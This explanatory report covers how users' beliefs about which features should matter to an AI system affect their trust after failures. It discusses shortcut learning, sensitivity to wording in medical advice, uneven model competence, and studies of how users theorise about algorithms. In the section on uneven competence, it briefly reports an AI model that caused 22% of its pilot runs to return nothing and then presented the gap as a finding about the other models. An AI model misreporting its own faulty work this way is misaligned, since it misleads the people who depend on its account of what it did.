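# How users' folk theories of what should matter shape trust after AI failures

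## What is a folk theory of what should matter to an AI system?

A folk theory of relevance is an informal belief about which features of a case should affect an AI system's answer and which should not. Most users hold such beliefs without putting them into words. For example, someone using a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies will suppose that the answer depends on the animal's muzzle, ears and coat. Hardly anyone would think to add that the ground under the animal should make no difference. To find out whether people would notice a bad program, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained one on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the program answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal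 looked like.

Suppose this program calls a husky a wolf twice, once in a photograph so blurred that the animal is little more than a grey shape, and once in a sharp photograph of a husky standing on snow. The first mistake is an ordinary error, meaning a wrong output that the user can explain by the difficulty or ambiguity of the case. A person might have made it too. The second becomes an irrelevant-feature failure once the user attributes it to the snow. This definition depends on what the user believes, so a user who wrongly blames the snow will react as if it were the cause, while a user who never thinks of the snow will see only a baffling mistake.

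Intuitively, the husky on snow damages trust more than the blurred one. Testing this intuition requires distinguishing between terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### Features, folk theories and mental models

A feature is any property of an input that can affect a system's output, such as a word, a background colour or a patient's age. A system's sensitivity to a feature is how much the output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. If the husky is moved from snow to grass and nothing else changes, the answer flips, so the program is highly sensitive to the background. Anyone with access to the program can measure sensitivity, but irrelevance is the user's judgment. A feature is irrelevant if the user thinks it should not affect the output, whether or not it carries useful information. A user can therefore consider snow irrelevant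 even though it perfectly predicted the label in the 20 training photographs.

The term "folk theory" comes to AI from psychology by way of research on social media. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, uses it for the intuitive, informal theories people use to explain what a technological system does and decide how to behave towards it. For example, an imagined Facebook user wants to keep posts about being queer away from her intolerant family. She believes that the platform matches the meaning of a post to people's interests, so she adds tags that her relatives would never follow. This works for a month, until the company changes something. DeVito notes that a folk theory can be useful without fully explaining the mechanism, and that people can hold self-contradictory theories for a long time. Experts can hold folk theories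 too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, counts slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" as folk theories once people stretch a true remark about training into an account of the whole system, and finds that researchers hold informal and technical accounts side by side.

A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is the user's internal representation of a system, and it must let the user answer what-if questions about what the system will do with a given input. It can do this even if it is wrong about the machinery. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can work without knowing the thermodynamic cycle. Folk theories cover more, including ideas about what the builders wanted and what materials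 they used. For the wolf program, "If I crop out the background, the answer will stay the same" is part of a mental model, while "They must have trained it on thousands of animals, so it knows what a wolf looks like" is part of a folk theory.

Most research on folk theories concerns what users think a system does. A folk theory of relevance also covers what they think it should do, which can be different. A user who learns that the program relies on snow can immediately correct their mental model and predict its next answer almost perfectly, but they may still think that snow shouldn't affect the answer.

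### What users expect a model to use and to leave out

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) formalized this idea in *How do I fool you?* by dividing the features of a case into desired features (D), which the user expects the model to use; ambivalent features (A), about which the user is indifferent; and prohibited features (P), which the user expects the model not to use. For the wolf program, the muzzle would be desired, the snow would be prohibited, and the animal's pose would be ambivalent for many users.

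Their interest was in black boxes, systems whose inner workings the user cannot see, and in the simpler models that engineers offer as explanations of them. Write B for the black box, E for the explanation, and L(E, B) for how far the two disagree, which in the simplest case is the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani then assume that a user trusts B on the strength of E exactly when

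- every feature in D appears in E,
- no feature in P appears in E, and
- L(E, B) is no larger than some small tolerance.

To fill in the lists of desired and prohibited features, two researchers showed 47 law students 37 features from a set of American bail records. They asked which features were relevant to predicting whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, and which a model should omit. Race and gender were by far the most common choices for the prohibited list. Earlier jail stays and earlier failures to appear in court were the most common choices for the desired list. The researchers then used these lists in a user study of trust in a bail model.

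The scheme usefully distinguishes two ways a model can violate a folk theory: using a feature that users think should not matter, or ignoring one that they think should. A bail model that ignored a defendant's record of missing court dates would violate the law students' expectations even if it never used race. But the scheme is cruder than the beliefs it describes, because it treats a model that gives race a tiny weight as no better than one that relies mainly on race. It also assumes that users can sort the features in advance. The students had a list of 37 features, but users of the wolf program have no list, and many will realize that they object to the use of snow only when they learn that the program uses it.

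### Two reasons to leave a feature out

People object to factors in the prohibited category for two different reasons. A user wants the snow in a picture ignored because it seems irrelevant to which animal is shown. Many people want race left out of bail decisions because using it seems wrong, and they would object even if it improved the predictions.

Both kinds of objection turn up when researchers ask people for their reasons. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They proposed eight properties of a feature that might explain why people judge it fair or unfair to use. Three concern information: whether the feature is relevant to the decision, whether it can be assessed reliably, and whether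 it causes the outcome. The other five are closer to ethics, and include whether the feature is private, whether the person chose it, and whether it stems from membership of a sensitive group. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their answers, more than any other property. That figure includes reasons for calling a feature fair as well as unfair, so it does not measure how often people object on grounds of relevance, but it suggests that people give a lot of weight to information even in a setting as morally charged as bail.

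A companion study, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (also 2018), by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, came closer to separating the objections. It asked 200 online workers whether it was fair to use each of nine features to predict reoffending, and then whether it would be fair if the feature made the predictions more accurate. Someone who objects to a feature only because it is uninformative should stop objecting at the second question. Approval did rise, but the ranking of the features held, with race and sex still among the lowest. Age greatly improved the accuracy of the researchers' own models, yet respondents still rated it as distinctly unfair. The rise in approval is slightly overstated, because the researchers discarded the few respondents who approved of a feature at first and then objected on hearing that it helped. The questions were also about fairness,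 and a person can think a system is unfair and still expect it to perform well.

Different evidence bears on the two objections. A user who learns that, in one valley, wolves come down only in winter and huskies never leave the village might accept snow as a sensible clue. Proof that race predicts reoffending would not answer the moral objection to using it. Even so, respondents in the survey of 576 people disagreed mainly about factual matters, such as whether a feature causes crime, and reasoned in similar ways once they agreed on those. A folk theory of relevance therefore includes factual assumptions, some of which will be wrong.

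### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Other research, including *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. For a user of an AI system, both definitions mean roughly a willingness to depend on the system in the expectation that it will perform well. Reliance is what the user does with an output, whether they follow, adjust or ignore it.

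Trust influences whether people rely on a machine, but doesn't determine it. In the account that Lee and See adopt, beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and whether people act on those intentions depends on circumstances. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so isn't worth the effort. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. Students in an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), called AI bad at mathematics but used it anyway, one of them because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

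Measurements support this. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often overall (r = 0.425). But within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlation was negative, though in one group it was too weak to distinguish from zero. The overall correlation therefore seems to come from differences between the groups, and is weak evidence about whether a more trusting person relies more on the AI.

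*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and observed behaviour to measuring reliance. A study that swaps them risks confusing its result. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust scores do not show it. A user who learns that the wolf program was detecting snow might give it a low trust rating but keep accepting its answers because checking each photograph takes too long. The questionnaire would then record a loss of trust that doesn't appear in the user's behaviour.

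Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it is lower. A fall in trust after a failure may therefore be an improvement.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which people base their trust. Performance is what the system achieves, including its record, reliability and competence at the task. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. These categories draw on research on trust between people, where the counterparts are ability, integrity and benevolence.

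People also infer one basis of trust from another. A user who watches the wolf program get nine photographs in ten right will guess that it recognises wolves in some sensible way, and one who knows it is meant to tell animals apart will guess that it examines animals. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences clash with observation or with each other, and to be more fragile when it rests on a single basis. In these terms, users learn only about the program's performance from the blurred husky, but they learn about both its performance and its process from the husky on snow.

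That gives the intuition about the two huskies reasonable theoretical support, but Lee and See did not compare errors of these two types, and much of what they say about inconsistency comes from studies of managers and colleagues. They were also writing about machines whose rules engineers had mostly written down, so a machine's purpose was a fair guide to its process. The wolf program picked up its rule about snow from the photographs, not from an engineer, and users have less reason to infer how a trained system works from what it is for.

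### Three kinds of evidence and a hypothesis

Experiments on this question show participants different kinds of errors. Some show errors on cases that people find easy, such as a sharp photograph of a husky on a lawn labeled "wolf". The participant knows that the case was easy but learns nothing about the cause of the error. Others show unreasonable errors, which are answers that a competent person would almost never give in that case. An example would be a more general image program labeling the husky "toaster". The two kinds overlap, but an error on an easy case can still be reasonable. Someone who knows little about dogs might mistake a husky for a wolf even in perfect light, though nobody would mistake it for a toaster.

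In a third group of experiments, participants discover that a model used an irrelevant feature, usually because an explanation points it out. This can happen even when the model makes no error. For example, the wolf program correctly labels a wolf on snow, and the user can still learn that the label was based on the snow. These experiments show how people react to a process they reject, but not whether a failure caused by that process would reduce trust more than some other failure.

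The central hypothesis is that when two failures have the same consequences, and the system is otherwise equally accurate, users lose more trust after a failure they attribute to an irrelevant feature than after an ordinary error. Comparing the sharp husky on snow with the blurred one is not enough to test this, because the two differ in difficulty as well as in the cause that the user sees. The test also needs an error on an equally easy photograph where the user has no irrelevant feature to blame. If trust falls just as far there, the easiness of the case explains the loss and the folk theory of relevance adds nothing. The comparison must also hold constant the reason users object to a feature. Users who lose trust in a bail model because it uses race may do so more because they disapprove morally than because they doubt its competence, and in that case their reaction would be a poor guide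 to how users react to a model that relies on snow.

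## Why do AI systems respond to features that people consider irrelevant?

AI systems respond to features that people consider irrelevant largely because training rewards correct answers, regardless of which features produced them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose the photographs for their wolf program so that snow would indicate a wolf, but ordinary training data contain similar patterns that nobody planned.

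### How training favours a shortcut

An image classifier such as the wolf program uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a photograph into an answer. The weights start out random. During training, the program receives a photograph and outputs a probability that the animal is a wolf. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the program gives the correct label a lower probability. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then moves on to the next photograph. After many rounds, the features that best predict the label have the most influence on the output.

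The label on a training photograph is only the word "wolf" or "husky". It doesn't record whether the person who wrote it was looking at the muzzle, the ears or the ground. If one program detects muzzles and another detects snow, but both give the same outputs for the training photographs, they have the same loss, and nothing in the training procedure favours the one a person would choose.

The unwanted feature can even be a better clue than the intended one. Suppose a program can detect only two features, a long muzzle and snow, and is trained on 100 photographs of wolves and huskies. The muzzle is an imperfect clue because some wolves face the camera and some huskies have long muzzles.

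| What the photograph shows | Wolves | Huskies |
|---|---|---|
| Long muzzle, snow | 40 | 0 |
| No long muzzle, snow | 8 | 3 |
| Long muzzle, no snow | 2 | 8 |
| No long muzzle, no snow | 0 | 39 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The rule "a long muzzle means a wolf" classifies 84 photographs correctly, and the rule "snow means a wolf" classifies 95 correctly. The two rules give different answers for 21 photographs, and the snow rule is right for 16 of them. No combination of the two features classifies more than 95 correctly, so a program that ignores the muzzle loses no accuracy.

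The first adjustment to the weights already favours snow. Engineers commonly define the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Say the program starts by giving every photograph a probability of 0.5, and codes each feature as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. Each photograph then pushes a feature's weight up by 0.5 if the feature points to the correct label and down by 0.5 if it points to the wrong one. The total push is

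- for snow, 0.5 × (95 − 5) = 45
- for the muzzle, 0.5 × (84 − 16) = 34

By the end of training, a simple program of this kind gives the muzzle some weight, but it answers according to the snow whenever the two disagree. If someone uses it in a region where half the wolves and half the huskies stand on snow, it will get about half its answers right, while the muzzle rule would still get 84 in 100. Snow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

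An AI system can also learn a shortcut that is no more accurate than the intended feature. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes research indicating that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, tend to learn the easiest feature that is sufficient for the task. A pale area at the bottom of a picture is probably easier to detect than a muzzle, which can appear at any size and angle.

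### Shortcuts in ordinary data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that shortcut learning was the common cause of many puzzling failures of the 2010s. The researchers demonstrated it with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. It used position. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing.

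Ordinary testing doesn't expose such a rule. Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern appears in both. The star-and-moon network did very well on new pictures that followed the old arrangement. Developers can tell the three rules apart only by testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, and they have to think of the difference first. A system can therefore score very well in testing and still reach users with a rule that none of them would accept.

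Some of the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues describe come from nature. Cows usually stand on grass, so networks learned to use grass as a sign of a cow and failed to recognise cows on a beach. One network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Other shortcuts come from the way people collect data. A program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well at several hospitals but badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with the pneumonia rate there. The newsgroups classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built had a similar fault and failed on posts from new websites.

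Collecting more data does not reliably solve this problem, because very large datasets also contain systematic patterns. A system's design can help. A convolutional network searches for the same patterns everywhere in an image, so it could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. But the designer has to know in advance that position should not matter. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations about it. Those expectations are folk theories of relevance, and a system reflects them only if someone builds them into its design, data or tests.

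### Predictive features that people cannot see

Networks also use patterns that, unlike the snow, are almost invisible to people, such as very fine variations between neighbouring pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that a person would notice no difference, but a trained network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They then gave each altered photograph the mistaken label and trained a new network on these photographs, which to a person looked simply mislabelled. The new network still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about what ordinary photographs show.

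The faint patterns kept working on new photographs of the usual kind, whereas snow failed as a cue as soon as the setting changed. A user who calls the patterns irrelevant is right that no person would use them, but wrong if they mean that the patterns carry no information about the animal. Geirhos and colleagues note that copying human decision rules is not always the goal, since in medicine people may want a system that does better than they do.

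A tiny disturbance can change the pattern, and therefore the system's answer, without visibly changing the picture. A user who sees only the picture can't attribute the failure to any feature unless somebody tells them about the pattern.

### Why wording and layout affect language models

Before a language model processes a sentence, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. A common word such as "headache" may be a single token, while the misspelling "headahce" may become several fragments that rarely occur together. Capital letters and extra spaces can also change the split. A difference that a reader barely notices can therefore give the model a noticeably different input. Tokenization also helps explain why earlier models miscounted the letters in common words, because they received a number for the whole word instead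 of its spelling.

The style of a text also helps to predict what comes next. A message in lower case with five exclamation marks tends to draw a different reply from a formal letter, so a model that ignored style would predict text less well. Developers later train the model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, but this training discourages a response to style only if the training examples happen to reveal it. A patient who types in lower case wants the model to respond to their meaning and ignore their typing, but the model learned from text that didn't separate the two.

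This explanation is plausible in general but hard to confirm for any single failure. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a large system needs for a task, or whether the system computes and uses them. Its experiments use small artificial tasks for that reason.

### How to measure sensitivity

Researchers can measure sensitivity without knowing the mechanism. They take n inputs, change one feature in each, hold everything else fixed, and count how often the output changes. If f(x) is the system's answer to input x, and x′ is the same input with the feature changed, then

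sensitivity = (number of inputs for which f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / n

Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers need to subtract this variation when they measure the effect of a change to the prompt. If 12 in 100 answers change after they add typos, but 5 in 100 change when they rerun the original prompts, only the difference of 7 percentage points counts as an effect of the typos.

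A system can also be sensitive to how people type without becoming less accurate. If six of the 12 changed answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, the accuracy score would stay the same, even though the people who wrote those 12 prompts would have received different answers because of their typing.

### A test with patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied this method to medical advice in *The Medium is the Message*. They used 61 synthetic summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, excluding cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. They altered the messages in nine ways: changing or removing the patient's gender; making the language more hesitant or more dramatic; adding exclamation marks, typos or blank space; and putting the text entirely in lower case or entirely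 in capitals.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, each answered every version three times. The researchers used the smaller Llama model to sort the answers by three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a clinical resource. They then subtracted the rate at which answers changed when the models received the original message again. The table gives the remaining change, in percentage points, for six of the nine alterations.

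| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Clinical resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra blank space | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

All these effects were statistically significant except the effect of blank space on clinical resources. Many of the changed answers recommended less care. Judged against clinicians' decisions, the alterations increased the rate at which models wrongly told patients to look after themselves by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The models wrongly steered female patients away from a clinic more often than male patients. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a developer who checked only the accuracy score would have missed the problem.

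On a separate set of 1,333 cases, in which the models had to name the disease, every alteration reduced accuracy, by about 7 points on average. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. Their figures only weakly support this, because accuracy fell by 7.5 points on plain written cases and by 7.6 points in conversations of several turns. The harder, open-ended question may explain more of the drop than the conversation does.

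The dramatic rewriting had the largest effect but was also the least controlled test. The smaller Llama model wrote these versions, and they were 10 to 15% longer than the originals. A doctor might also reasonably take dramatic language as a sign of how severe a symptom is. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares models with clinicians on similar alterations, warns that changing the form of a clinical text can accidentally hide or play down medical information. The typos, capitals and blank space avoid most of these problems because they were added with simple text-editing rules, and they still changed the advice on self-management by 5 to 7 points. The researchers used a model to classify the answers, though they checked samples by hand, and they had clinicians' judgments for only some of the messages.

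### Whether newer models are steadier

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models by late-2026 standards, and some earlier ones were far more erratic. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this history. One study found that performance varied when only separators, capitals and spacing changed. Another tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed which models performed best. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 45 points. Work that Gourabathina and colleagues cite found that irrelevant context could distract models and that the order of multiple-choice options influenced their answers.

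More capable models still have this problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) changed individual words in prompts, added padding and paraphrased the text, among other changes. The leading commercial models had higher average scores than models with publicly available weights, but lost about as many points when the prompt changed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Within each model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Letting a model reason before it answered made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

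Other tests found little or no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models to choose between protecting a living thing and protecting an object, such as a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour when it starts to rain. Rewording 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living thing first. The paraphrases had passed a strict check that they kept the original meaning, so the result does not extend to every possible rewording. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories hardly affected models applying explicit rules, and contrasts this with the models' susceptibility in open-ended evaluation. This might explain why dramatic language in the patients' messages mattered so much, since the models had no rule to apply there.

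Sensitivity therefore depends on the task and the alteration as well as the model. A typo might change a model's medical advice without affecting its choice between a dog and a painting. All of these measurements predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models released in November 2026, so they are only indirect evidence of how those models respond to layout and wording.

### Jaggedness in 2026

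Users who notice such failures often see them as part of a wider unevenness, called jaggedness, in which a system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the older examples of systems that miscounted letters or failed at a reworded riddle, yet could summarise vast amounts of text. Jaggedness concerns tasks rather than features of an input, but it can overlap with sensitivity to those features. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to a nearly identical one, sometimes because of a small change in phrasing or formatting.

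The best models now largely avoid the simple failures of older ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Mollick (2026) writes that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and now appears in taste and judgment. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched 35 major works and built a website in which Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. Mollick wonders whether these faults come from the model, his instructions or a difference of taste.

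OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Yet leading models did less well on tasks that the research group Epoch AI took from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

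In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too crowded to read. However, it was so good at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

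Results on freelance work show a similar pattern over a longer period. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index as the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI system's work at least as highly as a paid professional's. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The best system in July still fell short of the professional's work on about five projects in six.

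Researchers have made less progress explaining this pattern than finding examples of it. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says the systematic study of jaggedness is at an early stage. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring their own thinking, and that people's intuitions about how well a model will do from one task to the next are therefore badly wrong. The paper acknowledges that it only presumes these gaps cause jaggedness, and models have improved considerably since it appeared in March.

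Several of the recent failures also violate a folk theory of relevance, but unlike the husky on snow, they involve leaving out something that should have mattered. Astra neglected the limit it had set on the answers, and Fable explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's terms, these models left out a desired feature, whereas the wolf program used a prohibited one. A user may find an omission harder to notice because the answer contains no irrelevant feature to point to.

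## How do users work out what an AI system responds to?

Users mostly work out what an AI system responds to by watching what it does and guessing why. They rarely change one feature and hold everything else fixed, as researchers do to measure sensitivity. They also pick up ideas from friends and the news, and reason from what they know about people. Researchers in human-computer interaction first studied these guesses closely on social media, where an algorithm selects the posts in a user's feed, and later turned to chatbots.

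### Theories of the Facebook feed

*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly resemble the American population in age, gender, race and income. Of these users, 62.5% did not know that an algorithm filtered their feed. They thought it contained every post from their friends, and that they missed some because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had recently posted in one column and only the posts that Facebook had shown them in another.

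Some participants realized they had been blaming people for what the algorithm did. They had assumed that a friend who never appeared in the feed had stopped posting, left Facebook or chosen not to share things with them. One had taken a friend's silence to mean that the two of them weren't close.

Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether people knew about Facebook's feed algorithm, so long exposure to a system's output doesn't seem to be enough to reveal how it works. But all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook told them how many people each post had reached and they inferred from the numbers that posts were being filtered. Of the 15 participants who knew, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. With only 40 participants, though, it is hard to tell whether adjusting a feed leads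 people to notice the algorithm or noticing it leads them to adjust the feed.

The study also found that many participants thought Facebook should choose whose posts to show based on closeness. One insisted that their brother belonged among the friends Facebook mostly showed. When the researchers let participants rearrange their friends into "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, they moved 43% of them on average. Yet they moved only 17% of individual posts, and more than half came to appreciate the filter once they saw that it hid things like birthday greetings between other people. A user's general rule about what should matter can apparently be stricter than their judgment of particular cases.

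*First I “like” it, then I hide it*, by Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), described the participants' ten theories a year later. Quartz, a news site, listed them in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

| Theory | What the user thinks decides whether a post appears |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | How often the user interacts with the person who posted it |
| Global popularity | How many people like it or comment on it |
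| Format | Whether it is plain text, a photo or a video |
| Narcissus | How similar the person who posted it is to the user |
| Original content | Whether it is new or shared from another page |
| Control panel | The user's settings and what they have hidden before |
| Loud and quiet friends | How much each friend posts |
| Fresh blood | Whether the friendship is new |
| Eye of Providence | Whatever an all-seeing Facebook has inferred about the user |
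| Randomness | Chance |

Most of these theories concern things that users can see or do, but they were less helpful as guides to action. When the researchers asked the 40 participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds, the participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories, and eight could not think of a way to do it.

### Where the theories come from

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 from a university community in the American Midwest to trace the sources of such beliefs. Each participant discussed Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, whichever they posted to most. The interviewer made a card for each factor the participant thought might affect who saw their posts, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. The participant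 then received cards with factors that other people had mentioned, such as location or time of posting, and could add them or leave them out.

About nine in ten participants drew on their own experience of the platform. One noticed that Instagram searches seemed to depend on hashtags, started adding them to photographs, got more attention, and concluded that hashtags mattered most. Another reasoned that content must affect the feed because Facebook had a button for hiding similar content. An exchange student from Singapore ruled out location because posts from friends in the United States did not rank above posts from friends at home. This is a reasonable informal test, but location was not the only thing that varied. The student may have been closer to the friends at home, which could have hidden an effect of location.

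Half of the participants combined their own observations with information from other people or the media. One already suspected that likes affected the Facebook feed, and became convinced when their boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said so. Others reasoned from the company's motives. One thought that Instagram favoured celebrities because it made money from them.

DeVito and colleagues judged that about 61% of the theories were flexible and 29% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant, who claimed to understand only 10 to 20% of how the Facebook feed worked, tripled the number of factors in the second round. Another rejected every new card and trusted only personal observation, which was typical of people with rigid theories. The flexible share may be too high, however, because accepting a card takes little effort and some participants might have done so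 to be polite to the interviewer.

Interviews are too slow for large samples, so *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. It then used two more samples of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. Like interviews and card sorting, this method shows what people believe but doesn't test whether they are right.

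### Testing a mental model by prediction

A mental model has to let the user answer what-if questions about the system, so researchers can test one by showing the user examples of what the system does and asking them to predict its outputs for new inputs. Researchers then compare the percentage of correct predictions with the percentage expected from guessing.

Someone who guesses on 30 two-choice questions will get 15 right on average. They will get 18 or more right about 18% of the time, but 24 or more less than once in a thousand attempts. A single participant's score of 18 (60%) is therefore weak evidence of a mental model, while a score of 24 (80%) is strong evidence that the participant has found some pattern.

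The pattern a user finds may not be the one the program uses. Suppose a user thinks the wolf program relies on the animal's muzzle, when it actually relies on the snow. The two rules give the same answer for 79 of the 100 training photographs described earlier, so this user would predict the program's answers to those photographs with 79% accuracy. Researchers who want to know which features the user has in mind must ask about them, as well as asking for predictions.

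### Three conditions for predicting an algorithm

Popowski and colleagues used both methods to test a theory of which algorithms people can predict. They argue that a user has to notice the concept behind an algorithm's behaviour, hold it in mind as one idea, and apply it to new cases. Each step gives one condition:

- The concept must be available, meaning that it comes readily to mind in that setting. The number of likes is available because every post displays it, but hardly anyone would think of the proportion of commas.
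- The algorithm must be compact, meaning that its behaviour forms a single unit in the user's mind. Likes, views and reposts can merge into "engagement", but likes minus toxicity plus recency cannot merge into anything familiar.
- The algorithm must be aligned, meaning here only that it applies the concept as the user would. If the user and the algorithm disagree about which posts are funny, the user's predictions will be wrong.

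All three depend on the user. Most people would struggle to predict the answers of a program that separates American crows from common ravens, but an ornithologist might find it easy. The algorithm's technical complexity is not one of the three. A large language model that decides whether a post is about politics has billions of weights, yet most people could predict its answers because they know what politics is.

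The researchers recruited 1,250 Americans online and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter, about 50 people per algorithm. They chose the algorithms to cover every combination of the three conditions.

| The algorithm favours posts with | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| The most likes | None |
| The most severe toxicity | None |
| The highest value of likes minus 20 times reposts, divided by views | Compact |
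| The highest proportion of commas among the punctuation marks | Available |
| The most likes, after some posts swap places at random | Aligned |
| The closest connection to winter, vaguely defined | Available and aligned |

Participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. It contained posts that the algorithm ranked very high or very low, but no explanation. They then saw ten pairs of new posts, predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. Finally, they made 30 more predictions without feedback and described how they thought the algorithm worked.

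Participants predicted 85% of rankings correctly for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% for the other 20, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others. In the researchers' statistical model, no single condition or pair of conditions had a reliable effect, but the combination of all three multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about six, beyond what the single conditions and pairs contributed.

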